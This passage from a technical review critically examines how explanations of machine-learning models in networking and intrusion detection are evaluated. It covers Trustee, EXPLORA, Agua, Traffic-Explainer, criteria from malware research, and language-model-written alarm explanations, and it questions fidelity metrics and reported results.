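The VPN study also shows the limits of fidelity. Jacobs and colleagues changed the three bytes the tree uses in the VPN recordings to look like those of non-VPN traffic. If the tree described the network correctly, the network should then have misclassified every VPN recording, but its F1 score did not change.

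| Bytes altered | The network's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

The tree had matched every decision on the original test data, but it wrongly predicted what would happen when those bytes changed. The misplaced header had shifted many bytes at once, so the network had many other clues. As in the "*a* or *b*" model, the tree found one set of features that was enough to reproduce the output, but the network could also use others. The network did about as badly as a coin flip only when the researchers altered the first 128 bytes.

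The tree correctly showed that the network had learned a shortcut, but an engineer who deleted the three bytes the tree used would not have fixed the problem. Fidelity measured on ordinary test data cannot reveal this flaw in the explanation, because in those data the three bytes always change together with other bytes.

Something similar seems to have happened with Heartbleed, an attack that tricks a server into sending back part of its memory. Trustee's tree for a random forest trained on 13 kinds of attack recognized Heartbleed solely by the very large packets in the server's replies. Jacobs's group then generated 1,000 new attacks with packets of similar size, but closed each connection straight after the reply, whereas the original attacks had kept theirs open. The forest should still have caught the new attacks if it followed the tree's rule, but it caught none, and its F1 score for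 Heartbleed fell from 1 to 0. The researchers present this as a failure of the forest, but it also counts against the tree, which had a fidelity of 0.99 yet left out a clue that the forest evidently needed.

High fidelity can also hide failures on rare events. The test data contained three Heartbleed cases and 680,000 cases of another attack. A surrogate that disagreed with the model only on the three Heartbleed cases would still match it in more than 99.999% of these cases. Averaging F1 scores with equal weight for each of the 14 classes (13 attacks and harmless traffic) would reveal the problem, because missing one class entirely would limit the average to about 0.93. Trustee's pruning makes such omissions more likely because it keeps the branches that cover the most cases.

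For controllers, rare cases are often the important ones. Suppose a video controller makes 10,000 decisions, 50 of them with a nearly empty buffer. A tree that differs from the controller in only those 50 has a fidelity of 99.5%, although those decisions determine whether the video freezes. Metis addresses this problem in training by weighting the examples, but the fidelity score also needs to be weighted in the same way or reported separately for dangerous situations.

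Agreement between repeated runs has a similar weakness. Jacobs and colleagues extracted 50 trees from the Heartbleed classifier without the final selection step. Most agreed closely with the others, but a few had an average agreement of only about 80%. This measure compares the trees' decisions rather than their rules, so two trees could agree perfectly and still give an operator different explanations.

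### EXPLORA: judging a radio controller's explanation by its results

Controllers in mobile networks are also hard to explain because they often receive compressed data. *EXPLORA* (Fiandrino, Bonati and colleagues, 2023) examines a controller that divides radio capacity among three groups of users and chooses a scheduling rule for each group. Another neural network first condenses the controller's input measurements into a few numbers with no obvious meaning. SHAP can show which of these numbers mattered, but an operator still cannot tell whether the cause was, say, a long queue of unsent data.

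Fiandrino and colleagues also trained ensembles of decision trees to predict the controller's actions from the condensed numbers. The ensembles were right only 19% to 59% of the time, depending on the set-up. The researchers did not use the repeated correction that Metis and Trustee rely on, so the result does not show that those methods would do equally badly.

EXPLORA explains a network controller by what happens after each of its actions. It draws a graph in which each node represents an action, such as a particular division of capacity, and stores the bitrates, packet counts and queue lengths that followed. Links show which action came next. A small decision tree then summarizes the graph in statements such as "the controller changes both the capacity and the scheduling rule when it raises the bitrate".

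Fiandrino and colleagues judged EXPLORA by its speed and its effect on the network, and did not use a fidelity score. EXPLORA took 2.3 seconds on average, compared with up to 26 hours for SHAP. This difference matters to an operator who needs explanations quickly, but SHAP explains what led to an action, while EXPLORA describes what followed it.

One test of usefulness let EXPLORA replace actions that had led to poor results in the past. On an emulated mobile network, this raised the bitrate by 4% at the median and by 10% in the tail of the distribution. The graph therefore contains useful information about the consequences of actions, but the result does not show that the graph explains why the controller chose them, since a plain table of average results for each action could support the same replacements.

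The graph may also link an action to an effect it didn't cause. If the controller tends to give a group more capacity just as its users stop downloading, the queue will shrink anyway, but the graph will link the shorter queue to the extra capacity. Repeating an action in an emulator under identical traffic, with and without the change, would show which effects are real. Individual statements can also rest on little evidence. The published summary tree for one controller sorts only 21 data points, and its two branches for changing the capacity while keeping the same scheduling rule cover one point each.

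### Agua: explanations in an operator's own terms

Even a faithful tree can be too complicated to use. Patel, Han and colleagues used Trustee to extract a tree from Gelato, a controller for live video, and the tree still had 61 nodes after pruning (*Toward Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Systems with Concept-Based Explanations*, 2024). They proposed explaining decisions with concepts such as "rapidly depleting buffer", and developed the idea into a system called Agua, which they tested on three applications (*Agua*, 2025).

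Agua first has a language model read a survey of the field and propose concepts, which an operator can edit. The language model then describes each of the controller's inputs in words, and a program rates how closely the description matches each concept (low, medium or high). Next, Agua trains a small network to predict these ratings from the controller's internal activity. Finally, it fits a linear formula that predicts the controller's output from the ratings. The terms of this formula are the explanation. Agua uses the language model only during training, so explaining a new decision doesn't require it.

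Agua had higher fidelity than Trustee in every application. Here fidelity is the share of matching outputs, not an F1 score.

| Application | Trustee, full tree | Trustee, pruned tree | Agua |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video bitrate | 0.946 | 0.949 | 0.983 |
| Congestion control | 0.215 | 0.235 | 0.936 |
| Detection of denial-of-service attacks | 0.991 | 0.977 | 1.000 |

The lead is small except in congestion control. The congestion controller chooses from a range of steps, from halving the sending rate to doubling it. The metric counts near misses as completely wrong, so a tree that always chose the neighbouring step would score 0. Measuring the average error in the sending rate would show how much of Trustee's low score comes from near misses.

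Agua also has an advantage over Trustee, whose trees work from the raw measurements, because it uses numbers that the controller has already computed on the way to its decision. A simple formula may be able to reproduce the output from those numbers whatever the concepts are.

Fidelity does not measure whether the concepts are named correctly. If someone swapped the labels "increasing packet loss" and "decreasing packet loss" after training, the predictions and the fidelity would stay the same, but many explanations would be the opposite of the truth. A useful control would be to train Agua with randomly assigned ratings. If its fidelity stayed near 0.936, the high score would be no evidence that the controller's decisions depend on the named conditions.

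Patel's group also tested whether the language model's top concepts stayed the same when it described the same input repeatedly. On average, more than 80% of the overall top five concepts appeared in each run's top five. This is more impressive for video than for congestion control, because random choices would match 31% of the time with the 16 video concepts but 63% with the eight for congestion control.

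The researchers also used Agua to repair the congestion controller, whose sending rate swung widely on a stable network. "Rapidly increasing latency" appeared repeatedly in the explanations, so they gave the controller an average of recent latency and a longer history, and the swings stopped. The result is encouraging, but they changed the training settings at the same time. Without a test of the new settings alone, nobody can tell whether the explanation identified the right cause.

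The group acknowledges limits to fidelity, its main metric. The 2024 paper notes that fidelity does not measure how useful an explanation is in practice. The 2025 paper adds that when several lines of reasoning lead to the same output, an explanation like Agua's may not show the one the model used.

### Traffic classifiers and 6G

Newer work on traffic classifiers explains single decisions. Ponraj, Durairajan and Wang (2025) introduced Traffic-Explainer in *Building Transparency in Deep Learning-Powered Network Traffic Classification*. It gives each byte of a recording a weight between 0 and 1, adjusts the weights until the weighted recording preserves as much information as possible about the classifier's original prediction, and outputs the bytes with the highest weights. The researchers report that it improves on existing explanation methods by about 42%.

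This procedure searches for bytes that are enough to keep the prediction, so by design it would score well on a sufficiency test. For the VPN classifier, it might highlight a few header bytes and leave out many others that could replace them. A recording with half-weighted bytes is also out-of-distribution. Replacing the highlighted bytes with values from real recordings, as Jacobs and colleagues did, would be a more realistic test.

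Unusually, explanations from one of Traffic-Explainer's applications can be checked against a physical limit. The classifier uses round-trip times to successive points on a route to infer which undersea cable the traffic crossed, and the explanation identifies the step that decided the result. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 6,000-kilometre cable adds at least 60 milliseconds to a round trip. A step that adds only 5 milliseconds cannot be the crossing. If the explanation highlights such a step, it may still be faithful to the classifier, but then the classifier is using the wrong evidence.

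Engineers want models that forecast problems in 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, before they occur. *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on forecasting capacity, latency, coverage and reliability. It lists explainability among the open problems, along with inconsistent evaluation metrics and the gap between offline tests and live networks. It recommends keeping the forecast separate from the controller that acts on it, partly because engineers can then validate the forecast. If a model predicts a delay of 12 milliseconds one second from now, engineers can measure the delay a second later, but no later measurement shows whether the model's stated reasons were correct. Engineers therefore still need to test explanations by changing the inputs.

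Jacobs and colleagues recommend such tests, provided the altered traffic stays realistic. They also call for studies that measure how much network operators and security experts trust the model when they use its explanations. Since explanations can raise trust without improving decisions, it would be better to measure whether the experts can predict how a model classifies altered traffic.

The systems introduced since the 2022 call have no common test. EXPLORA was evaluated on speed and network performance, and Agua on fidelity and the stability of its concepts. Agua's comparison with Trustee comes closest to a shared benchmark, because both methods explained the same three models using the same data, but it compared only their fidelity. Papers also measure fidelity differently. For Metis's imitation of Pensieve, Meng and colleagues report 84.3% of decisions matched, while Jacobs and colleagues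 report an F1 score of 0.90. Without common data and a common formula, a reader cannot tell which result is better.

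## How are explanations of intrusion alarms tested?

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when it classifies some as an attack. A security analyst then decides whether the alarm is genuine and, if so, which traffic to block and which machines to examine. In *ExAI5G*, Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2026) describe how an analyst with an opaque detector must either trust an alarm without knowing its basis or ignore it and risk a breach. An explanation gives the analyst something to check, such as a burst of connection requests that they can look for in the server's logs.

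Security researchers have built a fuller set of tests for explanations than researchers in other areas of networking, because explanations in security must meet unusual demands. Attackers choose some of the inputs, so they may look for traffic that makes an explanation misleading or useless. Analysts also have time to examine only a few features of each alarm.

### Six criteria from malware research

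The set began outside networking. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six explanation methods on four neural networks. Two detected Android malware, one detected malicious PDF files, and one looked for vulnerabilities in source code. They used six criteria:

- **Descriptive accuracy.** Blank out the highest-ranked features and record the model's score for its original answer. A fast drop is good, as in the deletion test.
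- **Sparsity.** Scale the attributions to between −1 and 1 and measure how many lie close to zero. The more there are, the fewer features an analyst has to read.
- **Completeness.** The method returns a usable explanation for every possible input.
- **Stability.** Repeated runs on the same input give the same top features.
- **Efficiency.** The explanation arrives without delaying the analyst's work.
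- **Robustness.** An attacker cannot alter the input so that the explanation no longer reflects the prediction.

The need for completeness is the least obvious. For one harmless Android app, SHAP gave every feature a score of zero. Warnecke and colleagues attribute this to SHAP changing the input at random, since sometimes none of the changes affects the classifier's answer. An attacker who could cause this deliberately would leave the analyst with no explanation.

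Methods also differed greatly in efficiency and in sparsity, which is how few features they score highly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output back through the network, dividing it among the neurons of each layer until it reaches the inputs. On one malicious app, it scored 14 features above 0.2. LEMNA, which was designed for security and fits a mixture of linear formulas around an input, scored 2,048 features above 0.2 on the same app. LEMNA also took about an hour to explain the largest app, which had 530,000 features.

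Integrated Gradients had the best descriptive accuracy on three of the four systems, and LIME narrowly beat it on source code. LIME did poorly on the instructions of Android apps. It had only 500 altered copies to learn from, for inputs with up to about half a million features, so its poor result is partly due to limited computation.

In all four tasks, Warnecke and colleagues found features that had nothing to do with security but strongly influenced the predictions.

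### The same criteria on network traffic

In *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*, Arreche and Abdallah (2025) applied the six criteria to explanations of intrusion detectors. They tested LRP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which are white-box methods (they use the network's internal weights). The detectors were neural networks trained on three datasets: CICIDS-2017 (78 features and six kinds of attack), RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 (29 features, from real traffic) and NSL-KDD (41 features).

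To measure descriptive accuracy, they retrained the detector without the top features, as ROAR does. On RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, accuracy fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when LRP or Integrated Gradients ranked the features. On CICIDS-2017, it fell only from 0.85 to 0.79 with Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and it stayed level or rose with LRP. This is weak evidence against LRP, because CICIDS-2017 contains many overlapping measurements of packet size, so a retrained detector can use the remaining ones in place of those removed.

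All three methods were perfectly stable on single cases, as expected, since they do not sample at random. For rankings over many cases, three runs of LRP shared 65% of their top 20 features on both CICIDS-2017 and NSL-KDD. The CICIDS-2017 result is more impressive, because three random lists would share about 7% there and 24% on NSL-KDD, which has fewer features.

The run times, in seconds, varied enormously.

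| Dataset and number of cases | DeepLIFT | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS-2017, 1 case | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| CICIDS-2017, 2,500 cases | 95.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| CICIDS-2017, 10,000 cases | 1,323.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, 1 case | 2.15 | 14.1 | 7.4 |
| RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, 10,000 cases | 651.6 | 9.2 | 5.3 |

Arreche and Abdallah conclude that DeepLIFT is impractical for explaining large numbers of cases in real time. But it took 14 times as long to explain four times as many cases, which suggests that something else grew too, perhaps the number of background cases it uses as baselines. LRP took longer to explain one case than 10,000 on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021, so its measured times are probably mostly start-up time. An operator can't use them to work out how long each explanation would take on a live network.

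To test robustness, Arreche and Abdallah adapted an attack that other researchers had designed to fool LIME and SHAP. They added a feature with random values and checked whether it replaced the feature the detector is biased towards at the top of the explanation. The random feature often reached the top three, though white-box methods generally resisted the attack better than LIME and SHAP had in an earlier study. That advantage may not last, since an attacker facing a gradient method would presumably design an attack against it.

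Their completeness test, unlike that of Warnecke and colleagues, counts an explanation as valid if changing its top two features can change the predicted class. For port scans, in which an attacker looks for open ports, LRP scored 100% on RoEduNet-SIMARGL2021 and 0% on CICIDS-2017. The score depends on the detector as well as the explanation, because a third feature may keep the alarm on, as *b* does in the "*a* or *b*" model. Comparing the score with the result of changing two random features would show how much of it comes from the explanation.

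LRP ranked first on the most criteria, but Arreche and Abdallah advise against using any of the three methods on a live network yet, partly because of the delays and the risk of attack.

### Expert knowledge as the right answer

None of the six criteria checks whether an explanation fits what experts know about an attack. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, try to supply this missing reference. They use two catalogues from the organization MITRE: ATT&CK, which describes attack techniques, and D3FEND, which describes defences. From these they derive a set *F* of features that should matter for each kind of attack, and compare it with the set *E* of top features in an explanation:

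$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|E|} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|E \cap F|}{|F|}$$

Suppose the expected features for a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with traffic, are the packet rate, bytes per second, flow duration and number of connection requests. An explanation lists the packet rate, the number of connection requests, the port, the packet size and the time-to-live counter, which revealed which traffic was malicious in one of the datasets that Jacobs and colleagues examined. Two of the five listed features were expected, so precision is 0.4. The explanation includes two of the four expected features, so recall is 0.5.

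Suppose the detector recognizes attacks only by the time-to-live counter. A faithful explanation would list the counter and score 0 on both metrics, while a program that ignored the detector and copied the expected features would score 1. The metrics therefore measure plausibility. They could help to find bad detectors only if other tests had already shown the explanations to be faithful.

Alquliti and colleagues applied SHAP to three detectors trained on CICIDS-2017: a random forest, a deep neural network, and CNN-BiLSTM (a network that also looks for patterns in sequences). The next table shows recall for lists of different lengths. The last column shows the expected recall of a random list, assuming the detectors used all 78 features.

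| Features in the list | Random forest | Deep network | CNN-BiLSTM | Random list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.51 |

The random forest's explanations matched the experts' expectations no better than chance for lists of up to 20 features. This may be because the forest relies on artefacts of the dataset, or because the experts' sets of expected features are poor. All three detectors' explanations came from SHAP, so the comparison cannot show whether another explanation method would do better.

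The expected feature sets for two kinds of attack, bots and infiltration, are empty, so every explanation of these attacks scores zero. Alquliti and colleagues acknowledge that the sets need refining. The metrics also cover only attacks that the detector classified correctly. False alarms have no expected features, although analysts particularly need explanations that expose them.

In a short follow-up, *Multi-Viewpoint Evaluation of Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Aggregated and Consensus Metrics*, Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025) extend the metrics to several explanations of one alarm. Their method scores the union of the explanations (the features listed in any of them) and the intersection (the features listed in all of them). The preliminary results cover only the union, with two explanations and one class of attack.

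The union had higher precision and recall than a single explanation. The gain in recall is weak evidence, because adding features can never lower recall. The union of two five-feature lists can contain up to ten features, so a fairer comparison would be with a single list of ten. The two explanations came from networks trained on different data, so their union may not describe either network.

### Do explanations of the same detector agree?

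SHAP and LIME may disagree about an alarm because several features carry the same information. In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing such features before training would make the two methods agree. They tried six ways of selecting ten features, then measured how many of their top five features SHAP and LIME shared, counting a feature only if both methods gave it the same sign.

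Feature selection generally helped on synthetic data. When the researchers added exact copies of useful features, the best approach was to group correlated features and keep one from each group. When they added pure noise instead, this approach did worse than most others, because it could keep features from groups that contained only noise.

Results on real traffic were mixed. Feature selection slightly increased agreement between SHAP and LIME on CICIDS-2017, but in one case the detector's performance fell by about 5%. On Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, SHAP and LIME already agreed well when all the features were used, and some kinds of selection reduced their agreement on the order of the features.

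Even the modest gains may overstate the benefit. Ignoring signs, two random lists of five features share half their features on average when drawn from ten, but only about 7% when drawn from 70. Agreement can also rise because the detector gets worse. In one synthetic test, choosing features at random gave the best agreement on order but much lower accuracy, possibly because only one useful feature was left for the methods to agree on.

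Kumar and Thing (2024), in *Evaluating The Explainability of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared a global explanation with local ones. They used Trustee to extract a decision tree from each detector and followed a path from its root to a leaf. They calculated the share of features on that path that were also among SHAP's top features for the same traffic. The average share over three paths was 0.381 for the HorusEye detector, 0.167 for Kitsune and 0 for ENIDrift.

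HorusEye had the best agreement between SHAP and the tree, but this means little because the tree did not describe the detector. Kumar and Thing measured the tree's fidelity with *R*², and HorusEye's tree scored −1.365, worse than always predicting the average. The same tree was perfectly stable, with the same top ten features in all three runs.

Another reason to doubt Kitsune's score is that Kumar and Thing report results of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 on the three paths, which average 0.367, not 0.167. They also conclude that Trustee is more stable than SHAP, but in their table SHAP matches or beats Trustee on every detector where they tested both.

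Kumar and Thing also tried three general-purpose suites, including OpenXAI and Quantus, but none supported the detectors' custom models. SHAP took 626 seconds to explain 1,000 packets for Kitsune. At that rate, the full recording of about 760,000 packets would take five and a half days.

### Explanations written by language models

Analysts may find a written explanation easier to use than a list of scores. In *eX-NIDS*, Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a connection record, told it that a detector had flagged the connection as malicious, and asked why. An augmented prompt also included feature definitions, protocol names, and the location, reputation and connection history of the internet addresses.

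Two experts checked the explanations of 50 malicious connections by hand. They counted an explanation as correct only if all its arguments were correct. They also checked whether each explanation used the recorded values properly and whether it contained invented or false facts.

| Model and prompt | Correct | Uses values properly | No false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, basic | 26% | 84% | 42% |
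| Llama 3, augmented | 36% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4, basic | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4, augmented | 80% | 100% | 92% |

The extra context helped. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 generated an explanation describing source port 57050 as unusual, although computers routinely use such high port numbers for outgoing connections.

But an explanation can cite recorded values accurately even when those values are wrong. With the augmented prompt, GPT-4 cited a connection's duration of over 71 minutes as a possible sign of unauthorized access. The record lists a duration of 4,294,920 milliseconds, or 71.6 minutes, but it also lists 47 milliseconds for the traffic in each direction, which fits the data rates. The larger number is almost certainly an overflow error, because a 32-bit counter of microseconds wraps around at 4,294,967 milliseconds, 47 more than the recorded duration. Houssel and colleagues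 present this explanation as an improvement, and in their definition of factual consistency they treat 71 minutes as the correct reading of a nearly identical value.

A more basic limitation is that the prompt contains nothing from inside the detector, so the language model explains why the traffic might be malicious, not why the detector raised the alarm. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 and Llama 3, but they would still lack this information. Researchers could test for false reassurance by labelling harmless connections as malicious and counting how often the model still argues convincingly that they are malicious.

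Sheikhi and colleagues do give their language models information about the detector, which classifies traffic from connected devices on a 5G network. The prompt contains the five features with the largest Integrated Gradients scores and a rule from a surrogate decision tree. The tree has 16 rules and a fidelity of 99.7%. But harmless traffic and the two most common attacks make up 99.7% of the test data, so a tree could score about as high while missing all six rarer attacks.

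An automatic check then scores whether the wording matches the sign of each attribution, and the four language models scored between 0.91 and 0.99. These scores mostly measure how well the models follow the prompt, which tells them to describe a feature's value as "high" or "large" if its attribution is positive and "low" or "small" if negative. The sign shows which way a feature moved the output, not whether its value was large. For one harmless connection, three of the models described 519 seconds as "low", as instructed, and the fourth described it as "high".

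Sheikhi and colleagues also had a larger language model rate each explanation from 1 to 5 for how useful it would be to a security professional. Two human experts rated 20 explanations, five from each model, on the same scale.

| Model that wrote the explanation | Experts | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

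The judge gave higher ratings than the experts for every model and ranked Qwen2.5 first, while the experts clearly preferred Phi-4. The judge's averages cover 20 explanations per model and the experts' cover five, so the choice of examples may explain some of the difference. The judge's instructions may also have raised its scores, because they reserve the top mark for explanations that suggest a type of attack or a next step. The judge was given only the text, so it could not check whether the suggestion was right.

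The experts had no access to the detector either. Its most influential features included the time since the start of the recording and the running number of the connection. Sheikhi and colleagues consider the importance of timing consistent with what experts know about intrusions, and one explanation described connection number 598,269 as a sign of a high volume of connections. But both numbers increase as the recording goes on, so they mainly show when a packet arrived. If the attacks took place at particular times, the detector could recognize them by when they occurred. Moving the same attacks to another part of the recording, with new times and connection numbers, would show whether the detector still raises the alarm.
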